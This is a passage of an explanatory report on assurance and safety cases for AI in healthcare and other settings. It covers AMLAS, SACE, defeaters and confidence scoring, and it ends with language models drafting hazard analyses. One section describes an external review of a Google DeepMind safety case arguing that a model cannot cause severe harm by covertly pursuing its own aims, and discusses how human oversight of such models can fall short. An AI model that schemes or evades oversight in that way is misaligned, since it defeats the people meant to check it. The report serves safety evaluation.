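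A hospital could test G8 by introducing the referral tool in stages, as three sites in Britain's National Health Service did with AI for prostate biopsy reporting. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) describes how pathologists first worked without the AI to provide a baseline. In the next two phases, they completed their diagnosis, including any extra tests, and locked their report before opening the AI's output. The researchers recorded important disagreements, which had to be settled before the report became final. Of 1,613 cases, 1,049 involved AI assistance. The same approach would show the hospital where the specialist and the tool disagree before anyone depends on the ranking. The hospital would need to measure again once specialists see the ranking first.

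### Frameworks for the model, the system and the whole

Researchers at York have published reusable argument structures for different levels of an AI system. At the lowest level, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers a model trained for a particular purpose. Developers begin with the hazards of the wider system and work out what the model must do to help control them. They turn this into measurable requirements, justify their choice of data, explain how they trained the model and verify it on data they did not use in development. Finally, they test the model as part of the system.

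For the referral tool, H-1 might lead to a requirement that the model rank as urgent at least 98% of letters about patients who later turned out to have cancer. The training data would have to include short letters and letters from every practice. AMLAS would supply most of the argument for G7.

An AMLAS case focuses on the model, but human work also affects the case. How accurate the model needs to be depends on how many of its errors people will catch. People also produce the training data. If developers train the tool on specialists' past rankings, some of those rankings will reflect something a clerk learned by telephone. The model would then be learning from decisions based partly on information missing from the letters, and the developers would not know this unless they had studied the booking office.

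One level up, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the system in its surroundings. Developers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous situations and decide how it will stay safe in them. They then set safety requirements, justify the design, plan for failures and verify the result. They must also show what happens when the system meets conditions outside its intended use, such as a handwritten letter that the referral tool cannot read.

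*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument about the wider system on SACE. It allows that system to be a procedure as well as a machine, and includes human oversight among the risk controls. SACE could therefore support much of G8, G10 and G11. It fits G9 less well, because the clerk does part of the safety work that the tool may disrupt, rather than supervising the tool or being someone it might injure. Preston and colleagues hope to develop a human-centred framework to use alongside AMLAS and SACE, which suggests they also see something missing.

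The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument joins the levels. It is balanced because it includes weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it links social, ethical and technical claims, and grounded because it follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards. Habli and colleagues place an ethical argument above the argument about system safety. In it, developers justify the trade-offs to the people affected or their representatives. In the referral process, ranking more patients as urgent would reduce dangerous delays but lengthen the routine queue. G1 has a justification for the limit on dangerous waits, but the hospital would also have to explain why the extra routine waiting is acceptable.

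The BIG argument also covers general-purpose models. If the referral tool uses another company's language model, the hospital needs evidence about that model's risks and safeguards as well as its performance on letters. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update such a model outside the user's control. The test results supporting G7 could then apply to a model that the hospital no longer uses.

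Ethical claims need specific evidence too. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply assurance cases to the fairness of a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They object to reducing fairness to one statistic, checking it only around the time of deployment, and considering only the person who receives the prediction. For the referral tool, the hospital could compare how often it misses urgent illness in different groups of patients. It should also check whether patients wait longer because their doctor writes briefly, and whether clerks would be blamed for the tool's mistakes.

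Habli and colleagues add that staff cannot oversee an AI system properly if they do not feel safe disagreeing with it. This point belongs under G8, where a hospital might otherwise record only test scores. The BIG structure helps a hospital find such omissions, but the hospital still has to collect the evidence.

### What component-level cases leave out

Preston and colleagues' review of 22 British projects gives some idea of what developers leave out when they concentrate on the technology. The exception was the Welsh ambulance project, whose researchers observed and interviewed staff, then used a model called SEIPS to study the people, their tasks and tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environment. They also mapped everyone with an interest in the system. They then recommended how to use the AI tool in the ambulance service's existing work.

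Other teams often used "human-centred" in a narrower sense. One project built a model to predict whether a driver busy with another task could safely take back control of an automated car. The team involved users in its evaluation but, in the reviewers' view, studied only the interaction between driver and AI. A project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but the reviewers could not tell whether the team had considered the whole farm system. Studying the pickers' existing work could have revealed further hazards.

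The reviewers counted one project that studied the wider work system. That looks slightly too low, because the 22 projects included SAM, which used FRAM to study how intensive care nurses give infusions. The reviewers also worked for the centre that grew out of the programme, and they judged in hindsight what each team could have done. They cannot show that a wider study would have found a hazard that mattered. Even so, if the referral case followed the usual pattern in these projects, it would contain plenty of evidence for G7 and little for G8 to G11.

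### The AI Clinician

One of the 22 projects concerned the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The model learned from records of past treatment, with a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a penalty if not.

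In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this system. Because there is no agreed best dose in sepsis to judge recommendations against, clinical experts defined four situations in which too much or too little of a drug would be clearly dangerous. The table shows how often clinicians had given such doses in an American database. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient needs fluid.

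| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated and high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

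The original model recommended these doses less often than clinicians had given them in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in C could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then changed the model's reward to subtract 30 points for every unsafe dose, a figure they found by trial and error, and retrained it. Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

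The team also used old records to estimate how well patients would do under each policy, since no patient had received treatment chosen by either model. On a scale based on the reward, the original model scored 99.5, the retrained model 90 and the clinicians about 0. The retrained model was bound to score somewhat lower than the original because the new reward included extra penalties.

This is a good example of connecting a hazard to a technical change. A reader can trace the argument from the danger of raising an already high blood pressure, through scenario B, to the penalty in the model's reward. The improvement is modest, since the retrained model still recommended almost 19,000 unsafe doses. That count came from the training data and the four scenarios that the penalty targeted, so it is weak evidence about other dangers or other hospitals.

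The comparison with clinicians also depends heavily on scenario A, which accounts for almost three quarters of their unsafe decisions. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient was less ill in other ways, and suggest that the clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients in the data were near the end of life and no longer receiving full treatment, despite attempts to exclude them. In scenario B, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure.

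Some of the decisions counted as errors may therefore have been sound judgements whose reasons nobody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) gives a related example where an AI system recommends more fluid because its records are incomplete, but a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Before penalising a model for copying clinicians' apparent errors, developers should ask clinicians to explain a sample of them. Otherwise the developers may train the model to avoid sensible exceptions.

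Festor and colleagues did not claim that the system was ready for patients. An earlier paper had covered the data, and this project did not include testing on the ward. They therefore did not establish whether clinicians would recognise unsafe recommendations and act on good ones, or whether explanations would help them distinguish the two.

### What later studies found about the doctors

The group later studied some of these questions in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses for patients described on a computer. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the doses prescribed by doctors who saw no suggestion. The shift was 85 ml an hour when the system also listed the patient data that had influenced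 it most, so the explanation added no measurable influence. Doctors' opinions of the explanation's usefulness did not predict whether they followed the advice. Without a known correct dose, the study could not show whether the shifts would help patients.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether doctors would stop unsafe AI advice. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock intensive care room. For each patient, they chose drug doses, saw an AI recommendation and then said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give the drugs automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

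In 92% of unsafe cases, doctors either stopped the advice or referred it to a senior colleague. This higher figure overstates how well the check works, because doctors also asked for senior help in 36% of cases where the advice was safe. The doctors were under no time pressure. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice. In one unsafe case per doctor, a researcher playing the nurse tried to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe dose.

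*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but not clearly more at the explanations on it, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. For an assurance case, these studies give some support to the claim that unhurried doctors stop most extreme advice, but none to the claim that explanations make the check safer.

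The simulation also exposed a mismatch between the AI Clinician and ordinary work. Intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the bedside nurse to adjust the dose within a reasonable range. The AI Clinician recommends the dose itself, so it could take over part of the nurses' judgement as well as influence the doctors. An experiment in which a researcher plays the nurse from a script cannot show what patients would lose as a result. A complete assurance case would need a claim about the nurses' adjustments, much like G9 for the clerks.

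Evidence from real wards is still scarce for systems like the AI Clinician. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation of that system was under way. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) finds that most studies of AI-guided fluid treatment still rely on past records, and describes unsupervised use as premature.

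### Whether templates help

Building a case from scratch takes time and experience, so several researchers offer templates. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that can appear in an AI safety case. They combined these into patterns for common problems. One pattern, for systems that keep changing, includes claims that the system is still safe after an update and that its owner can reverse the update. In another, for decisions with no agreed right answer, the owner argues that the new process is at least as safe as the old one.

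These patterns could help a hospital that has never written an assurance case. The pattern for changing systems, for example, might prompt it to ask who would rerun the tests that support G7 after a supplier's update. A common vocabulary would also help reviewers compare cases.

Lee and colleagues' worked example shows how a completed template can hide a weak argument. In the example, a government pilots a process in which a language model replaces one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. The top claim is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for pairs of human reviewers and 2.8% for pairs of one person and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the process.

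Agreement is a poor measure of fairness, since two reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice. Automation bias could even increase agreement. The reviewers worked independently in the trial, but in use the AI is meant to give the remaining person written assessments to help them. If that person simply accepts the assessments, inconsistency will fall, but the second opinion will lose its value. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness, but the figures in their assurance case cover only inconsistency.

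The assurance case also uses "difference" in two senses. In the comparison with the 5% acceptance limit, the difference is 2.8%, which is the new process's total inconsistency. Elsewhere it is −0.2 percentage points, which is the change from the old process. If the limit applies to the change, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the new process would still pass. The template had a place for the limit, but filling it in did not ensure that the limit made sense.

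SCSC warns against treating an assurance case as a document to deliver instead of a part of managing the system. A template is less likely to encourage this if authors must contact the people who do the work to complete some entries. For each human check, the template could have entries for who carries it out, when somebody last tested it and which errors got through. It should also let authors write "no evidence" instead of inventing something to fill the space.

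## How far an assurance case can be trusted

The people who write an assurance case usually want the project to go ahead. Even if everyone is honest, a hospital team that has spent two years preparing the referral tool will probably notice evidence that the process is safe more readily than evidence that it is unsafe. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and the main objection to assurance cases is that they are prone to it.

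Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses the term "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. A team assigned to write such an argument has little reason to look for ways the system could be dangerous. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists a related criticism from Leveson, that engineers often try to provide assurance after the fact.

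In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson argued that a team following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. Another engineer thought the bias affected every form of regulation. The second view seems more plausible. A rule can force the hospital to carry out a hazard analysis, but someone still has to judge whether a late blood result is a serious hazard, and a team that hopes to launch on time may decide it isn't.

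### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes (Haddon-Cave, 2017). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed the safety case the year before the accident, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

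The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that, as a result, they collected documents instead of analysing risks. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the team left about 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", so nobody had shown that these hazards were under control.

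A hospital could mistakenly treat ten years of referrals without incident as proof that its official checks work, when clerks had been catching the errors by telephone.

According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. That goes further than Haddon-Cave's remedy, which was to write better cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles: a case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" matters most for the referral process, because a consultant hired to write the case is unlikely to know about the clerks' calls.

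*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that experienced practitioners already accept most of Leveson's points, and that mature regimes such as the UK's have largely acted on them. The Nimrod case was also British, although Risktec notes that the armed forces introduced their safety case regime only in 2002.

### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

There is very little evidence on how far an assurance case can be trusted. Leveson said in a 2011 presentation, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that there was almost no evidence that safety cases are effective. Researchers who favour the method largely agree. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write cases at the end of development. But they take confirmation bias seriously, and they point out that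 nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost.

The evidence for safety cases consists mainly of anecdotes and simple before-and-after comparisons. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, observes that major accidents used to recur in North Sea oil and have ceased since safety cases became compulsory there. But the industry also changed its regulator and its emergency equipment after the Piper Alpha disaster, so safety cases may account for only part of the improvement. An engineer in the 2014 mailing-list discussion, who had worked on a three-year rail project with 50 people, found that the safety case helped to check that nothing had been forgotten as staff came and went. This benefit is believable, but a good hazard log might also have provided it.

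Serious accidents are too rare for a hospital to learn from counting them whether assurance cases make a process safer. Researchers could instead give several teams the same process with known faults in it, ask half to write an assurance case and the other half to complete a hazard analysis and checklist, and count the faults each team found. This would show whether writing a case helps people notice problems, but not whether they would fix them.

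### Looking for reasons to doubt

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the job. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. In the 2010s, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method around defeaters called eliminative argumentation. The team lists every reason it can think of why a claim might be false, then tries to eliminate each one with evidence or a change to the system. Confidence comes from removing doubts rather than from accumulating favourable results. For example, a thousand correct rankings of ordinary letters are almost no evidence that letters with a missing page will be ranked correctly, so the team would address that doubt by testing a few dozen letters with missing pages.

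The referral argument includes the claim that the specialist corrects most wrong rankings and rarely overturns right ones (G8). The hospital might support the first half of this claim with a test in which, to use invented figures, specialists corrected 72 of 90 known errors, or 80%.

| Target of the doubt | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Last year the tool ranked 20 patients as routine who turned out to have cancer, and specialists changed only six of those rankings | Doctors who do not know the outcomes read the other 14 letters, mixed with ordinary ones, and find few signs of urgency |
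| The evidence | The test letters were two years old, so specialists could tell from the dates which referrals were part of the test | A repeat with new dates gives a similar result |
| The inference | The test took place in the tool's first month, and specialists have since seen a year of mostly correct rankings | A repeat now gives a similar result, and the hospital schedules further tests |

Six out of 20 is not "most", so the defeater refutes G8 as worded. But suppose the doctors find a sign of urgency in only two of the other 14 letters. If all six corrected letters also contained one, specialists corrected six of the eight rankings that anyone could have recognised as wrong, or 75%, which is close to the test result. The hospital can then keep G8 if it limits the claim to errors that are visible in the letter. The 12 patients whose letters showed no sign of urgency still waited too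 long, so the hospital has to rely more on the clerks' calls (G9) and on test results reaching the right person (G10).

The defeater against the inference is different because the test may have been sound. The test showed how specialists performed when the tool was new, but the hospital's claim is about how they perform now, so adding more letters to the original test would not help.

Each answer can have defeaters of its own, so the team needs a rule for stopping. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reviewers decide when to stop by examining the case from three viewpoints. In the positive view, they check that each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it and that every step has a justification. In the negative view, they search for defeaters and check the answers to them. Finally, they ask how much risk each residual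 doubt carries and who has accepted it. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

That standard helps a team decide which doubts to pursue, but the team cannot prove it has met the standard, because it cannot list doubts nobody has thought of. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the most dangerous omissions tend to be in how safety requirements deal with hazards. The paper attributes the failures of modern aircraft to such flaws in the requirements, not to software or equipment that engineers had failed to check against them. The hospital should therefore direct many of its defeaters at G6, the claim that it searched widely enough for hazards.

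### Recording the doubts

Teams often write defeaters too vaguely to be useful. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and turned these into a one-page template. Teams use it to record what the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, how they will deal with it, and whether it is open, mitigated or residual.

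One of the two case studies concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument was based on the assumption that combining sensors makes detection more reliable. But according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would reduce glare but not radar clutter, the other cause listed on the card. The template did not prevent this mismatch, but a reader can spot it because the cause and the remedy are on the same page.

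Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards help other teams. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its case with minor doubts that are easy to answer and leaves out the serious ones. The card's "who" entry partly guards against this. If the project team raised all 40 defeaters and the booking office raised none, a reviewer has good reason to ask the booking clerks what doubts they have.

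### What outside reviewers can add

People with no stake in a system's launch may find it easier to look for reasons against it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of this kind. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a safety case in which it argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Following a suggestion by Leveson, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

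A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It need not show that harm will occur. Two existing counter-cases apply to almost any decision process that includes AI.

One problem is relying on unspecified human oversight. Google DeepMind assumed that people would oversee the model at least as well as they oversee employees, but the published case did not specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. The reviewers add that AI can work faster than people and produce more than they can check, and that many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. G8 has the same gap if the hospital's only evidence is its review policy.

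The other is about relying on product testing alone. A test result applies to the version tested, and the supplier may have changed the model since. The testing software may itself contain errors. Even correct results do not show that the organisation will keep enough reviewers when money is short, or that its safety staff are competent. Excellent evidence for G7, that the tool ranks letters well enough, would leave all these questions open.

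Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. To support its limit of one long wait in a thousand referrals, the hospital needs about 3,000 referrals without a long wait. A limit of one in a million would need about three million at the same level of confidence.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or published it only as research. Some of what they found missing may exist in internal documents. A hospital could make an outside review more useful by giving reviewers the hazard log and test data and letting them interview clerks without a manager present.

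### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who receives a long argument may want to know how confident to be in it, preferably as a percentage. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this percentage. Most combine the probabilities of the supporting claims into a probability for the main claim.

In the referral argument, G1 depends on five goals, G2 to G6. The table shows how three simple formulas combine the hospital's confidence in them.

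| Formula | All five goals at 95% | Four at 95%, one at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the five figures | 77% | 16% |
| Take the average | 95% | 80% |
| Take the lowest | 95% | 20% |

The average gives an implausible result in the last column. G1 is true only if all five goals are true, so the hospital cannot be 80% confident in G1 while being only 20% confident in one of those goals.

Multiplying avoids this but assumes that the goals are independent, and several rely on the same checks. With five goals at 95% and no assumption about how they are related, the probability that all are true could be anything from 75% to 95%. Multiplying also gives a lower result when the same argument is divided into more goals. If the hospital split each goal in two and gave each half 95%, its confidence in G1 would fall from 77% to 60%, although it had learned nothing about the process.

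More elaborate methods deal with some of these problems. In a Bayesian network, the analyst states how likely each claim is for every combination of the claims that support it, which allows for dependence between those supporting claims. Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Both methods need many more numbers, most of which would be somebody's opinion. In eliminative argumentation, a team can report that it has answered, for example, two out of three doubts (called defeaters), but this count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

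In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance case. They found that researchers usually supported a formula with an example in which it produced a sensible result, but that the formulas could produce implausible results in other examples. They recommended further validation before anyone used such figures to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

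For each claim in the Google DeepMind case, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and rated its support in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not calculate a total, and they left numerical scores out of their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

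This criticism applies to overall confidence scores, not to measured rates. The hospital should report that specialists corrected 72 of 90 errors, with the margin of error, without turning that result into a claim such as "we are 93% confident that the process is safe". The manager would learn more from a short list of the weakest goals and why each is weak.

### Showing that the decision maker understands the case

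A sound case gives little protection if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that safety cases were originally meant to demonstrate understanding, and that this purpose is getting lost as organisations produce documents faster, partly with AI. People tend to think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes two additional documents.

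The Understanding Basis sets out why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It shows how the argument is tied to evidence, how well its parts fit together and which simplifications it relies on. Bloomfield borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are untrue but help people see what matters. An example is dividing referrals into "easy" and "hard". Difficulty varies by degrees, but the division makes clear why the tool and the specialist often fail on the same letters. The Understanding Basis would have to explain why the division is accurate enough for the decision.

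In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision maker states what they understand, what they take on trust from others and why, and what they do not understand. For each gap, they state whether the decision depends on it. The hospital's medical director may not know how the model calculates a ranking, but may only need to know how often it is wrong. Not knowing what the clerks notice in a letter is more serious if the safety of the process depends on their calls. The director would then have to find out, give a good reason for relying on the clerks, or withhold approval.

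Bloomfield also recommends "designed friction", meaning tasks that reveal shallow understanding. The director might have to explain the argument in plain words without help from software, or find the flaw in a convincing but faulty version. For the referral process, the director could usefully be asked which goals fail if a new screen hides the original letters.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the proposal in a 12-week role play, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A team of four acted as experts and decision makers at an imaginary company that wanted to use an AI system in its engineering work. As they examined the case, they widened the boundary of the system and added controls. They also decided to invest in further controls and evidence, which was less risky than their original decision to deploy. When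 they compared their case with guidance on threats from employees, they found dangers they had missed, such as the AI influencing staff. Having to write the personal statements led team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped to build the case.

The trial shows that a small, motivated team can use the method to find problems, but not that the method improves understanding. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of the decision maker's understanding, but nobody took them. There was no comparison group, the company had no real evidence to assess, and Bloomfield, who had proposed the method, supported the team. Another team might have found many of the same problems in a 12-week ordinary review.

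### Understanding that people cannot put into words

Bloomfield treats understanding as an inner state that people show through what they can do, so the Personal Understanding Statement can cover some tacit understanding even though it is a written document. In the trial version, decision makers have to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. A booking clerk who cannot say why a letter reads wrong would do badly at explaining but might be excellent at predicting which referrals will turn out to be urgent. An articulate manager could explain fluently but predict poorly. For tacit skills, the hospital should therefore give more weight to predictions on real letters than to explanations.

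The director does not need to learn the clerk's skill. Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", in which a decision maker relies on someone else's understanding and justifies doing so. The clerks' results on test letters would be a good justification.

The method also includes "felt unease", a sense that something is wrong with the case even if the person cannot say what. The decision maker records and investigates the unease, and it becomes a defeater if it remains after the investigation. This is probably the most useful part of the method for undocumented skills, but the trial version covers only the decision maker's unease. The hospital should also ask clerks, nurses and anyone else whose work the tool will change whether they feel any.

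It also needs a fair way to close such a doubt. In a meeting, a confident engineer can easily talk a clerk out of a worry that the clerk cannot explain, and the team might then record it as resolved. It would be better to ask the clerk to mark the referrals that cause the worry and to keep the doubt open until the hospital knows what happened to those patients.

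## Using AI to carry out the analysis

Much of a hazard analysis consists of long tables, which a language model can draft in minutes, although only the clerk can report a clerk's vague worry. Safety engineers now use such models to write hazard lists, STPA tables, HAZOP sheets and parts of assurance arguments. The analysis itself then becomes a decision chain in which a model writes a draft, an engineer reviews it, and managers act on what the engineer kept. The engineer can overlook a hazard missing from the draft, just as the specialist can overlook an urgent patient ranked as routine.

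### How a model drafts an STPA

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that leaves the first two steps of STPA to engineers. The tool sends the language model GPT-4o an image of their control structure, their losses and hazards, a short definition of an unsafe control action and some examples, and asks for a set number of new unsafe control actions. An engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. The tool then sends the list back to GPT-4o and asks for loss scenarios, which the engineer reviews in the same way.

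The team tried this on the wheel brakes of an aircraft, a worked example from the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful, but that count is much too high. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the scenarios dealt with those hazards. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. The judges marked all 22 as useful, although none could make the brakes safer, so at most 27 of the 50 scenarios were useful for analysing the brakes.

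The judges also rated only what GPT-4o wrote, and nobody counted the unsafe control actions it missed. Omissions matter more than wrong rows in a hazard analysis, because it is easier for an engineer to delete a wrong row than to think of a missing one.

ChatGPT and Gemini did poorly when Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked them to carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers (*Large language models powered system safety assessment*). Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, therefore restricts the model's role in its hazard identification tool and has an engineer check the work at set points.

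### What counts as a correct hazard

In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft a HAZOP for a portable water production system, using a series of prompts with worked examples. Experts on the system then judged the draft's coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The team sees a possible role for such models in the early stages of finding hazards, but advises caution.

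Comparing a draft with an existing worksheet takes less work, but the result can mislead. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* reports that four models, including Llama and Gemini, all scored above 86% for similarity to a reference, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A scenario can share most of its words with a correct one and still have the wrong cause. The models' safeguards were mostly procedures, which in a booking office would mean reminding clerks to be careful instead of changing the screen.

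*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on safety analyses from the car industry. All 3,000 cases in its collection concern a car that produces drive force when it should not, in different traffic and weather. The model describes the hazardous event and identifies who is at risk. It then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a risk class. Answers counted as correct if they matched the work of certified safety engineers.

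With a few examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the fault leads to the hazardous event was only 0.20. Wu and colleagues describe the models as generally good at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The best model, from the Qwen family, chose the correct risk class in 53% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 41.5%. The models were weakest at judging whether people could avoid the harm.

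Of the cases that needed special safety measures, the models wrongly rated 15% as needing none, and this rose to 41% when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. A reviewer should therefore not trust a rating more because it comes with a long explanation. The test covers one fault in one industry, and newer models may do better, so a hospital should test the model it intends to use on its own kind of work.

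### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that leaves less to the model. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording and doubtful references to standards. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF until an engineer fixes them or records a reason for overriding the check.

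Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, which they called "meta-STPA". Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) had already used STPA to study the risks of language-model tools and of engineers' interaction with them. Tetteh and colleagues went further by turning their results into 29 rules, 21 for writing an analysis and eight for keeping it traceable, such as logging every request to the model.

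They then asked models to analyse the tool and counted how many of the rules the analyses covered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight traceability rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered 12 writing rules and three traceability rules. A rule counted as covered if certain keywords appeared, and no practising safety engineer checked the analyses. The models' instructions also included the rules. In one run without those instructions, the GPT pair covered six traceability rules instead of three, so the count is a poor measure of an analysis's quality.

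Another experiment gives better evidence that the writing rules help. The team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented references. Adding the rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This shows that specific instructions improve what a model writes, but not that they help the model find more hazards.

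The choice of model also greatly affected the length of the analysis. For three ordinary systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183. More entries are not necessarily better, but an engineer reading a draft with 45 cannot tell from it that another model would have written four times as many.

### Doubts written by a model

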